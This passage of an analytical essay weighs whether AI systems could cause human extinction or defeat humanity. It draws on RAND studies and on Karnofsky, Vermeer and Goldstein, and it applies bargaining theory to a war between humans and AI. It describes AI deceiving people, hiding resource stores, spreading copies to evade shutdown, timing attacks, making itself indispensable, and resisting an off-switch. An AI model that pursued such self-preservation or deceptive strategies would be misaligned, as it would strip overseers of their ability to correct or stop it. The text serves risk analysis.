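| Nuclear war | Death from blast, fallout, cold and hunger | Destruction of data centres, grids and factories |

Disease, poison, hunger and suffocation all stop AI systems by removing the people who run the equipment they depend on. Losing even a small number of these people can be enough. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had several dozen control-room staff live at work for weeks to avoid catching COVID-19. Few people can do that job, and training a replacement takes more than a week.

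Power cuts from an attack or a solar storm harm people more slowly and much less evenly. Someone on a ventilator may die in the first hour, long before most people run short of water.

Nuclear war would harm both humans and AI systems, because it would destroy data centres and substations as well as houses. Soot from burning cities would also block sunlight and cool the ground, which would affect machines slightly less than humans. A solar panel that gets half its usual light still produces about half its usual power, but a summer freeze can destroy an entire crop.

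### RAND's extinction study

RAND, an American think tank, examined the most extreme use of such weapons in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They counted only the death of every human, so the collapse of civilisation would not have qualified. They also considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

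The team began with nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that setting them all off would probably leave survivors. A rough calculation shows why the explosions alone could not reach everyone. A 100-kiloton warhead flattens most houses within about 3 kilometres, an area of 28 square kilometres:

12,000 × 28 km² ≈ 340,000 km², or about 0.2% of the world's land.

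Cities cover little land, so nuclear explosions could kill a large share of humanity. Fallout and cold would spread much further. But Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and that even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that hunger after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which is most of humanity but not all of it.

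The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the ways a RAND team thought an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a role in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions or gain unauthorised control of the systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in human extinction.

The team considered an imaginary pandemic that killed 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 people would survive worldwide, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the survivors would be scattered. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 of them and a town of 10,000 would have one, so a viable community would depend on people finding each other.

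The team still judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not determine whether this was likely, but could not rule it out.

The same disease would be a disaster for today's AI systems. If 30 million people sustain them, as assumed earlier, about 3,000 would be left, scattered among mines, ports, power stations and chip plants around the world. According to The Sociable, the RAND team argues that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

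Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team did not think speeding up ordinary climate change would kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

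Releasing so much gas in secret would be very hard. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Three hundred megatons would be about 23,000 times that annual amount. But the emissions had gone on for about five years before the report, so the warning from monitoring would not be immediate.

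Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. The team ruled out only nuclear war with much confidence as a way to do it.

### What an AI would need to finish the job

The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need to cause extinction in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of killing every human
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
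- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.

The team argues that an attempt would fail if even one requirement were unmet. The need to run without human maintainers fits the evidence on power stations and chip factories. But it is less demanding than Cotra's self-sufficiency, because the AI would have to last only until it had found the survivors. A few thousand salvaged accelerators with their own solar panels might be enough, if the AI also had robots that could travel and fight.

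Heating might require even less. People would still be running the power stations while the AI accumulated the gases, and the warming would continue after the AI had stopped. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could then cause extinction without becoming independent. This looks like an exception to the team's rule, although such an AI would have to deceive a great many people for a long time.

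Requiring an objective of extinction also leaves out deaths caused as a side effect. Vermeer is probably right that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, but an expanding machine economy could kill people by taking farmland and releasing heat.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) appeared in September, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill off humanity. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, concealing their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities fall under RAND's requirements for control and deception, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed early versions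 of some of them.

Combined disasters would also make each requirement easier to meet. According to the RAND report, a disease would not have to be as lethal if another attack followed it, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

### If an AI had already won

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to human survival, replied that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that won control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

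The comparison overstates how easily people surrender. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in five days of fighting, and a German army was already in the country. Even then, the Dutch government continued the war from London. The Dutch who surrendered also expected to live, and people who believed that their enemy meant to kill them all would have much less reason to give up.

The reply makes RAND's estimates of how many people would survive each disaster less important, though it does not challenge them. Remote communities protect the species only if nobody has the time and power to search for them, and an AI in control might have both. It would already have the physical systems and human cooperation on RAND's list. It would still need a motive for killing everyone and a way to manage without workers, but it could order people to build the robots and factories that would replace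 them.

So RAND's case against a sudden extinction still holds, but its broader conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause applies only if humans can keep an AI from taking control. RAND did not try to estimate how likely humans are to do so.

The Observatory also objected that an AI much more intelligent than people might use a method outside the three scenarios. The logic is fair, because RAND's hypothesis was about every possible scenario, and three examples could refute it but not confirm it. However, an unspecified method is impossible to assess, and the same objection would apply however many scenarios RAND examined.

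### Karnofsky on winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems with only roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone because there would be so many of them.

His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Suppose, in round numbers, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could run

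10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky estimates, based on a report by Cotra, that several hundred million AI copies could run at once. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the American armed forces, and perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

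He expects readers to object that people could unplug the servers. In his scenario, the AI systems behave well until they have a safe headquarters to run from. They might deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or recruit them by promising good treatment later. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. The headquarters could eventually have enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

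On today's chips, a population this large would use too much electricity to hide. If a B200 accelerator performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it could run ten of these copies. A population of 320 million would therefore need 32 million accelerators, which would draw about 58 gigawatts at 1.8 kilowatts each. That is around an eighth of average American electricity use, although more efficient chips would reduce the figure. A secret site with 1,000 accelerators would use about as much power as a large hospital and could run 10,000 copies, which is enough for a capable organisation but far too few to outnumber an army. To reach Karnofsky's numbers, the AI systems would have to use hardware that people knew about and believed they still controlled.

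Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems around the world would cooperate against humans. In that case, he says, many companies and governments having their own AI would not help humans. Without such cooperation, some AI systems could help find and stop the rest. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can cooperate without permission, but most of those agents were copies of one model.

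Like Cotra's warning about control, his argument doesn't depend on machines outliving humans, since humans could keep running the power stations. RAND's requirement that AI be able to operate without human maintainers is therefore reasonable for judging whether AI could cause human extinction, but too strict for judging whether it could defeat humans.

### Turning off a rogue AI

Human defenders would target what AI systems need to run. Cutting the power to a data centre immediately stops the AI systems there, while people lose only the services that the data centre provides. This works if the defenders know which data centres to switch off and still control the switches.

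In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers how to respond to a hypothetical AI that is outside human control, has copied itself around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He looks for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploding in space would not injure anyone on the ground, but it can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. Nobody knows what a pulse would do to modern equipment. Vermeer points out that a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The electricity grid is probably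 more vulnerable.

A weapon meant for machines might leave many chips intact while depriving people of power, water and communications. A global attack would probably take hundreds of nuclear detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover while people were still struggling. Vermeer thinks it unlikely that such an attack could meet all the conditions for success.

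Another option is to shut down the internet to stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. According to a Vox article about Vermeer's work, existing models already run in several data centres, so shutting down a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. The internet has no single off switch, and interrupting the routing of traffic would require most of the world's largest network operators to act together. Physically disconnecting it would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, which Vermeer considers impossible in the time available.

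Governments might find it easier to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. But this might hurt humans more than an opposing AI, because people need the names and an AI could store the addresses.

Any successful shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and armed forces. On a smaller scale, a failed update at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers in July 2022, and many could not pay by card or call for an ambulance. Existing copies of the AI would still run wherever they had power, and people would have to find them all without using the internet to organise the search.

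Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power that the AI would otherwise use. Hunter-killer AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Neither tool exists yet, but he thinks they are more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could give a hunter whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. They would also do less damage to power and communications than the other options. However, the vermin would use up computers that people needed, and defenders might lose control of a hunter powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI.

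Vermeer concludes that existing options are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. His results are bleak partly because he excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that required long negotiation with other countries. He says local measures would probably be better wherever defenders could identify the targets, and that governments could coordinate them quickly if they had planned in advance.

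RAND also tested how officials might behave in such a crisis by running a two-hour exercise four times, with players acting as senior advisers to the American president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computers.

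Before they learned the cause, the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the AI agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, including robots. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because Smith and colleagues wrote the agents' success into the scenario. But it suggests that a government could lose its best chance to act while arguing about whom to blame.

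An AI gets harder to shut down as it gains resources. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI controls a lot of resources before anyone detects the problem. They also found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

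Defenders could make the systems that both sides use harder to attack instead of disabling them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. Unlike an electromagnetic pulse, better security for a water plant does people very little harm and also protects them from human criminals. Nobody has shown that such security would stop an opponent much more capable than its designers.

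### Who has the advantage

Humans have the advantage today. People can turn off a data centre without losing their food or water, while an AI that killed most people would soon lose its power and repair crews. The advantage is much smaller if people have to use a global weapon, because both sides would lose the same grid and networks. But humanity would probably survive even a permanent blackout.

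People's advantage would shrink as machines took over the work they now do for AI systems. Solar-powered sites with stocks of spare chips would let an AI survive for years after an attack on people, and a fully self-sufficient AI would not be harmed by losing human workers. Robots could be used for attack as well as maintenance. RAND researchers studying advanced robots combined with AI found no straightforward regulation that would limit the dangerous combinations without hindering innovation. They urge governments to act before the robots are in wide use.

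Spreading copies over many sites would also help the machines survive. Suppose an order to shut down succeeds at each site 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The chance of stopping every copy at *n* sites is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 60% for 10 sites, 8% for 50, and less than 1% for 100. If a government could raise its success rate to 99% per site, its chance of stopping every copy at 100 sites would be 37%, so practice and good records of where the chips are would make a large difference.

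Human dependence on AI could reverse the asymmetry even if AI systems never became self-sufficient. At present, most people could live without AI for a month. But if AI ran the power grid, hospitals and food deliveries, and nobody remembered how to do those jobs without it, a shutdown might kill more people than the attack it was meant to stop. The threat to switch the machines off would then be less believable, which would weaken the human bargaining position. A shutdown would be much less deadly if hospitals could still work from paper records and grid operators still practised restarting power stations by hand.

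## Would unequal survival needs make war more likely or less?

Whether unequal survival needs make war more likely depends mostly on how much damage a war would do to both sides combined. While AI systems depend on humans, a war would ruin the AI systems, so there are many peaceful deals that both sides should prefer to fighting. Fewer such deals would remain once AI systems could survive without humans. The most dangerous time is probably shortly before then, when humans could still win but expect to lose their advantage soon.

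### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders don't simply agree in advance to roughly the outcome they expect from a war, instead of fighting. He gives the example of two people who have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

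In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of whatever the winner gets. This assumption is too simple for comparing survival needs, because one side might lose everything that keeps it running while the other loses little. Fearon's original version sets each side's losses separately.

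Let *p* be the AI side's chance of winning, *a* its cost of fighting and *h* the humans' cost, with both costs measured as shares of the disputed resources. The AI side expects *p* − *a* from a war, so it should refuse any smaller share. Humans expect 1 − *p* − *h*. If a deal gives the AI side a share *x*, humans keep 1 − *x*, and they should accept as long as

1 − x ≥ 1 − p − h, which means x ≤ p + h.

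The bargaining range therefore runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *h*, and its width is *a* + *h*. (Readers who check this against Goldstein's preprint will find a misprint at the upper end of his range. If war destroys a fraction *d*, the upper end should be 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).)

The numbers in these examples are invented:

| Situation | p | a | h | AI shares that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
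| Evenly matched sides | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| AI dependent on humans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Self-sufficient AI | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.78 to 0.9 |
| Self-sufficient AI, with humans dependent on it | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.78 to 1 |

The dependent AI stands to lose a lot in a war because the fighting could kill the people who run its power stations. AI Impacts called such an attack suicide for this reason. The dependent AI would accept even a share of zero rather than fight. The self-sufficient AI would insist on a share of at least 0.78, and humans would fight if it demanded more than 0.9.

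Inequality alone doesn't narrow the range. If the costs in the second row were swapped, with 0.1 for the AI and 0.5 for humans, the range would run from 0.4 to 1, which is just as wide. The total cost determines the width of the range, and the side that would suffer less can get better terms. Self-sufficiency narrows the range because it lowers the AI side's cost without raising the human side's. If humans came to depend on AI, as in the last row, the range would widen again, but only by adding deals that are worse for humans.

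Costs also depend on what there is to gain. Fearon points out that a side with little to win has a high cost relative to the prize, even if it expects little damage. An AI system that wanted nothing humans have would therefore have a large *a*, no matter how tough its hardware was.

The examples also assume risk neutrality, meaning that a half share is exactly as good as an even chance of getting everything. People who regard losing as extinction would probably settle for less, which would make peace easier to reach but on worse terms for them. Suppose humans valued any share at its square root. A war between evenly matched sides would still be worth 0.4 to them, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.16, so the AI side could demand up to 0.84.

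Every row of the table contains a peaceful deal, so rational sides would fight only if something else went wrong. Goldstein discusses three causes of war: poor information, power shifts and a lack of focal points. Focal points are limits that both sides can recognise without negotiating them.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose both people in Fearon's example are certain they would win. Each then values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. In general, no deal is possible if the AI side's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than *a* + *h*. The gap has to exceed 0.6 for the dependent AI in the table, 0.2 for the evenly matched one and only 0.12 for the self-sufficient one. The same misjudgement could therefore be harmless while the AI depends on humans and lead to war once it is self-sufficient.

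Goldstein expects serious misjudgements because humans are made of carbon and AI systems run on silicon. Nobody has seen how weapons designed for one would work on the other, and biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to a chip. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from. Test scores don't help much either, since nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of victory.

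Much of this uncertainty is about how long each side could survive. If humans think the AI systems would stop within three days of a general strike by power workers, and the AI systems think they could last ten years on salvaged chips and solar panels, the two sides will disagree sharply about who would win.

Both sides could be equally unsure and still arrive at similar odds, so uncertainty doesn't have to produce disagreement. Goldstein accepts this but thinks they would probably disagree anyway. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and many people may refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent, which amounts to putting the AI side's chance of winning at zero. If the AI side put it at 0.5, the gap would rule out a deal between the evenly matched sides but not a deal with the dependent AI.

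Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so anyone who attributes a war to differing estimates must also explain why the sides don't share what they know. Before the war of 1904, Japanese leaders were willing to compromise with Russia, which badly underrated their army. The Japanese could not correct this by announcing that their army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

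An AI system with a hidden store of chips and solar panels would have the same problem. It could prove that it could survive a shutdown by showing humans the store, but they would then know where to find the chips and panels. Humans who described their shutdown plans in detail would likewise help the AI system evade those plans.

In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish hidden strength from hidden costs. If both sides know *p*, the AI side's chance of winning, but not each other's costs, a mediator can propose that the AI side get a share equal to *p*. That share is inside the bargaining range whatever the costs *a* and *h* are, so both sides should accept. If *p* depends on secret information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a weak side would gain by pretending to be strong. An AI system's need for human workers affects both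 its cost of fighting and its chance of winning, so a mediator could not fully solve the problem of secrecy about that need.

Hidden costs can still cause a war when one side makes a single demand and the other must accept it or fight. Suppose the AI side makes the demand and doesn't know *h*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If it demands *p* + *z*, humans fight whenever *h* is less than *z*, and the chance of that is *z* ÷ 0.2. The AI side can therefore expect

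(z ÷ 0.2) × (p − a) + (1 − z ÷ 0.2) × (p + z),

which is largest when *z* = (0.2 − *a*) ÷ 2. A self-sufficient AI with *a* = 0.02 would choose *z* = 0.09 and run a 45% risk of war. With *a* = 0.1, the best choice carries a 25% risk. If *a* is 0.2 or more, the AI side does best by demanding only *p*, which humans would always accept. In this example the AI system takes larger gambles as it becomes more independent, without becoming any more hostile or less rational.

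There is some historical evidence against giving hidden military strength too much weight. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent refused to back down. Leaders did often revise their view of how willing the opponent was to fight.

### When humans expect to get weaker

Even with perfect information, two sides can fail to reach a deal that would suit them both because one cannot trust the other to keep it later. This is called a commitment problem. It can arise from a power shift, which is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war.

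Imagine two decades in which the disputed resources are worth 1 each. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, a war would cost them 0.2, and the winner would keep everything in both decades. War now is therefore worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2

to humans. If they keep the peace, the most the AI side can give them in the first decade is 1. What they get in the second depends on how well they could fight by then, because the AI side will offer no more than it must. If their chance has fallen to 0.1 and a war would cost 0.1, fighting would be worth nothing to them, and the AI side could leave them with nothing. Peace is then worth at most 1, so they attack. If their later chance is 0.5, they can secure 0.4. Peace could then be worth as much as 1.4, and a deal is possible. The dividing line is a later chance of 0.3.

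Both sides would be better off if the AI side could promise humans 0.4 in the second decade whatever happened, but by then it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining side can fight without expecting an attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

Independence far in the future creates no such pressure, and neither does independence that AI systems have already reached:

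| Stage | Humans' chance now | Humans' chance later | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence far off | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Independence approaching | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Independence reached | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row is the only one in which humans gain by attacking. In the bottom row they have no reason to fight because they would almost certainly lose, and the AI side would not have to offer them close to 1.

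Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift towards AI. Models improve predictably as companies train them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up AI research. Growing independence from human workers would be a further reason, since the AI side would be more likely to win a war and would lose less by fighting, even if the models became no more intelligent.

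History has many examples of the same fear. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing military power. But Fearon doubts that this worry caused the First World War by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them more willing to risk war. Similarly, a government that expected an AI system to become independent of humans might be less patient with it after catching it misbehaving.

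What humans would lose by attacking also matters. If they relied on AI so heavily that they would lose 0.5 by shutting it down, war now would be worth only 0.9, and they would do better with a generous peace in the first decade even if they expected nothing in the second. An AI system could therefore protect itself during the dangerous period by making itself useful. It could also protect itself by hiding its progress, although this would worsen the information problem. Goldstein adds that the rising side might foresee an attack and strike first, although an AI system that still needed human workers would have much to lose by striking.

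The rising side could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. An AI population could, for example, leave humans in control of chip production. In the two-decade example, peace would be possible if this kept the humans' later chance above 0.3.

Some AI systems might be able to make promises that people cannot. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that developers could retrain an AI to bind its later behaviour, or use tools that examine its workings to verify a commitment. His model covers bargaining between AI systems, and humans might be unable to check the same evidence. Strong commitments can also cause conflict. If one side binds itself to demand 50% of what is in dispute and the other binds itself to demand 70%, neither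 can lower its demand to reach a deal.

### Gradual shifts

Goldstein cites Fearon's later work for the idea that rational sides may be able to bargain their way through a gradual power shift but not a sudden one. However, that work deals with power that changes with the resources one side concedes. Power that grows by itself over time needs a separate calculation, which Fearon's 1995 article provides.

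Let δ be the weight that humans give to next year's benefits relative to this year's, *p*₁ the AI side's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance from next year on. Let *h* now be the cost of a war in years' worth of the disputed resources. Fearon's condition for humans to attack is

δ × p₂ − p₁ > h × (1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, *h* = 1 and *p*₁ = 0.3, humans attack if *p*₂ is above about 0.34. They would attack to prevent a jump to 0.5 but not a rise of 4 percentage points. In later years, the rise needed to trigger an attack is slightly larger, so an AI side that gained 4 points a year could go from a 30% chance of winning to near certainty in about 17 years without humans ever gaining by attacking.

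In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) considers bargaining over territory, which makes its owner stronger. The equivalent here would be power stations, mines and chip factories that humans hand over to AI control one at a time. If each small transfer only slightly changes the odds of winning a war, there is always some concession too small to be worth fighting over, so the two sides never go to war.

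That peace may still turn out badly for the weaker side. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals the share it controls, and one side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands. That side can take an extra *h* × (1 − δ)² each round. With the numbers above, that is 0.01 a year, so an AI side that started with 30% would control everything after 70 years, without a war. The humans would agree to each step of their own displacement, and they would be right each time that the next step wasn't worth fighting over.

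The concessions can also end in a stable division if extra resources affect the odds of winning less strongly. Suppose a gain of ten percentage points in control adds only five points to the chance of winning. With the same losses from war and the same patience, the AI side's share would settle at 70% from almost any starting point.

A large, indivisible concession is more likely to cause a war. Fearon's example is land beyond a river or mountain range, where the first piece gives its owner a sudden military advantage. Since the machines can't last without new chips, handing over the last few chip factories could matter more than all the earlier transfers, though people might not realise this at the time.

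Goldstein identifies two other disputes in which the deal itself would shift power: whether AI systems may improve themselves, and whether humans may keep an off-switch. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, while humans who gave it up might never get it back. Baliga and Sjöström call the general problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, which gave them more resources and a reason to return.

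Humans and AI systems could compromise over an off-switch even if it seems impossible to share. They could draw lots, for example, or give humans control of only some data centres. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are really commitment problems. Drawing lots would work if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

### The temptation to strike first

Striking first may be an advantage even if neither side expects its long-term power to change. Humans might win easily if they cut the power while every copy of an AI system was in a known data centre, but not after copies had spread to hidden sites. Baliga and Sjöström call a war preemptive if it is meant to forestall an immediate attack, and preventive if it is meant to stop a long-term decline.

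Suppose the AI side has a 0.7 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.3 chance if humans do. The AI will attack if its share is less than 0.7 − *a*, and humans will attack if the AI's share is more than 0.3 + *h*. A division can prevent both attacks only if *a* + *h* is at least 0.4. The dependent AI's case meets this threshold, with a total of 0.6. The evenly matched sides' total of 0.2 and the self-sufficient AI's total of 0.12 fall short, so in those cases each side would have reason to attack first.

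Fearon considers such an extreme case unlikely between states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to strike. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems worse. Software might be a stronger case than armies, since it can copy itself in minutes or hours, while an army takes days to mobilise.

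### Why a war might be hard to limit

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, concerns how far a war would escalate. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often limit a war by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline, or by not using nuclear weapons or gas. They can do this without a treaty because each side recognises the boundary and expects the other to respect it.

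Goldstein illustrates the choice with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair is for side A:

| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| A fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best if both hold back and worst if it alone holds back. If side A thinks side B will hold back with probability *q*, fighting a limited war is worth 0.4*q* to A, and fighting a total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). The limited war is better for A only if *q* is more than a half.

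Unequal needs make that confidence harder to get, because many of the usual limits depend on both sides having the same things to lose. Human enemies can spare each other's civilians, but any AI system might take part in the fighting, and destroying one copy of a model may do the AI side very little harm. A ban on biological weapons would protect people but not chips. AI systems may also have no cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities, where an attack could kill many residents.

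AI systems could still lose the data centres, transmission lines and chip factories they need, all of which are at fixed locations. Humans could offer to spare a power station if the AI side spared a reservoir. A self-sufficient AI population would have its own mines, solar farms and factories, and so might have recognisable territory for the first time. Self-sufficiency could therefore make a war easier to limit, although it would also narrow the range of deals that could prevent one.

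Fearon doubts that such coordination problems cause wars, because he thinks two sides who both prefer restraint could usually resolve the matter by talking. AI systems fluent in human languages should be able to propose detailed limits, but it would be harder to check compliance and make sure every copy had agreed.

The prospect of an unlimited war might also discourage anyone from starting one. If both sides expect a war to be more destructive, *a* and *h* go up and the bargaining range gets wider. So although a lack of focal points would make a war worse, it is unclear whether it would make one more likely.

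### Patience

A model's weights don't age, so an AI system might seem able to wait indefinitely. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analyzed bargaining between two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If each player loses a fixed amount per round of delay, and the one who loses less makes the first offer, that player gets the entire pie, however small the difference in their losses.

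The result is less extreme if delay shrinks the value of the pie to each player by a constant proportion. Let δ₁ be what a share next year is worth to the first proposer compared with the same share now, and δ₂ the equivalent for the other player. The first proposer gets

(1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁ × δ₂).

If an AI side with δ₁ = 0.99 bargains with humans whose δ₂ is 0.95, it gets about 84%. If both have 0.95, the first proposer gets about 51%. Without threatening anyone, long-lived machines could thus get much better terms from governments that face an election every few years.

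But an AI system that can last a long time may still be unable to wait. If it can't replace its accelerators, it loses capacity as they fail. Competition is probably a bigger problem. Its owner might replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI system might get to the disputed resources first. If there were a 30% chance each year that one of these would happen, a system that cared only about its own goals should give next year's share a weight of about 0.7. If it made the first offer to humans whose weight was 0.95, it would get only 15%, even though its model weights could last for centuries. A system that expected its successors to share its goals could be more patient.

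Nobody fights in Rubinstein's model, and the players agree on the first offer, so it shows who gets the better deal but not whether there will be a war. To assess the risk of war, we need to consider the power shift again. Patience makes the rising side less likely to attack. In the two-decade example, suppose the AI side has a 0.3 chance of winning now, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2. Attacking is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it waits, it gives up everything in the first decade but can take everything in the second. That is worth 1, so a patient system waits. If a rival had a 70% chance of replacing it before then, waiting would be worth only 0.3. It would then gain by attacking, provided that victory would also remove the rival. Fighting would reduce the payoff much more for a system that still depended on humans, so such a system should not attack even then.

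Patience has the opposite effect on the declining side, making it more willing to attack. With δ = 0.9, under Fearon's condition, humans would attack if the AI side's chance was about to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.34. If they gave next year only half the weight of this year, the chance would have to rise above 1, so they would never attack. People who cared a lot about their grandchildren would therefore have more reason to fight now than people who cared little about the future.

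A long-lived AI system would have good reason to postpone a war, but far-sighted humans might have good reason to start it sooner. The AI system's waiting would reduce the risk of war only if humans expected to stay strong enough to secure an acceptable share later.

### Limits of the model

The bargaining model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but humans have competing interests. The company that sells robots to an AI-run factory may profit from the power shift that a government fears, and rival governments may each want the strongest AI for themselves. A preventive attack that would benefit humans as a whole might never happen because no country wanted to give up its own systems. AI systems may be divided as well. Goldstein argues that they would not need a government to fight, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised guerrillas can sustain one. But a deal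 is harder to make with guerrillas, because a leader who signs it may not control the others.

Goldstein also assumes that both sides pursue their goals rationally. He considers this a demanding test of his argument, because he wants to show that war could happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Real leaders make mistakes, and AI systems may fail in stranger ways. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for the others, and it would be hard to estimate how much such an opponent would lose in a war. A system with no interest in what happens after its task ends would also have no reason to keep a long-term bargain.

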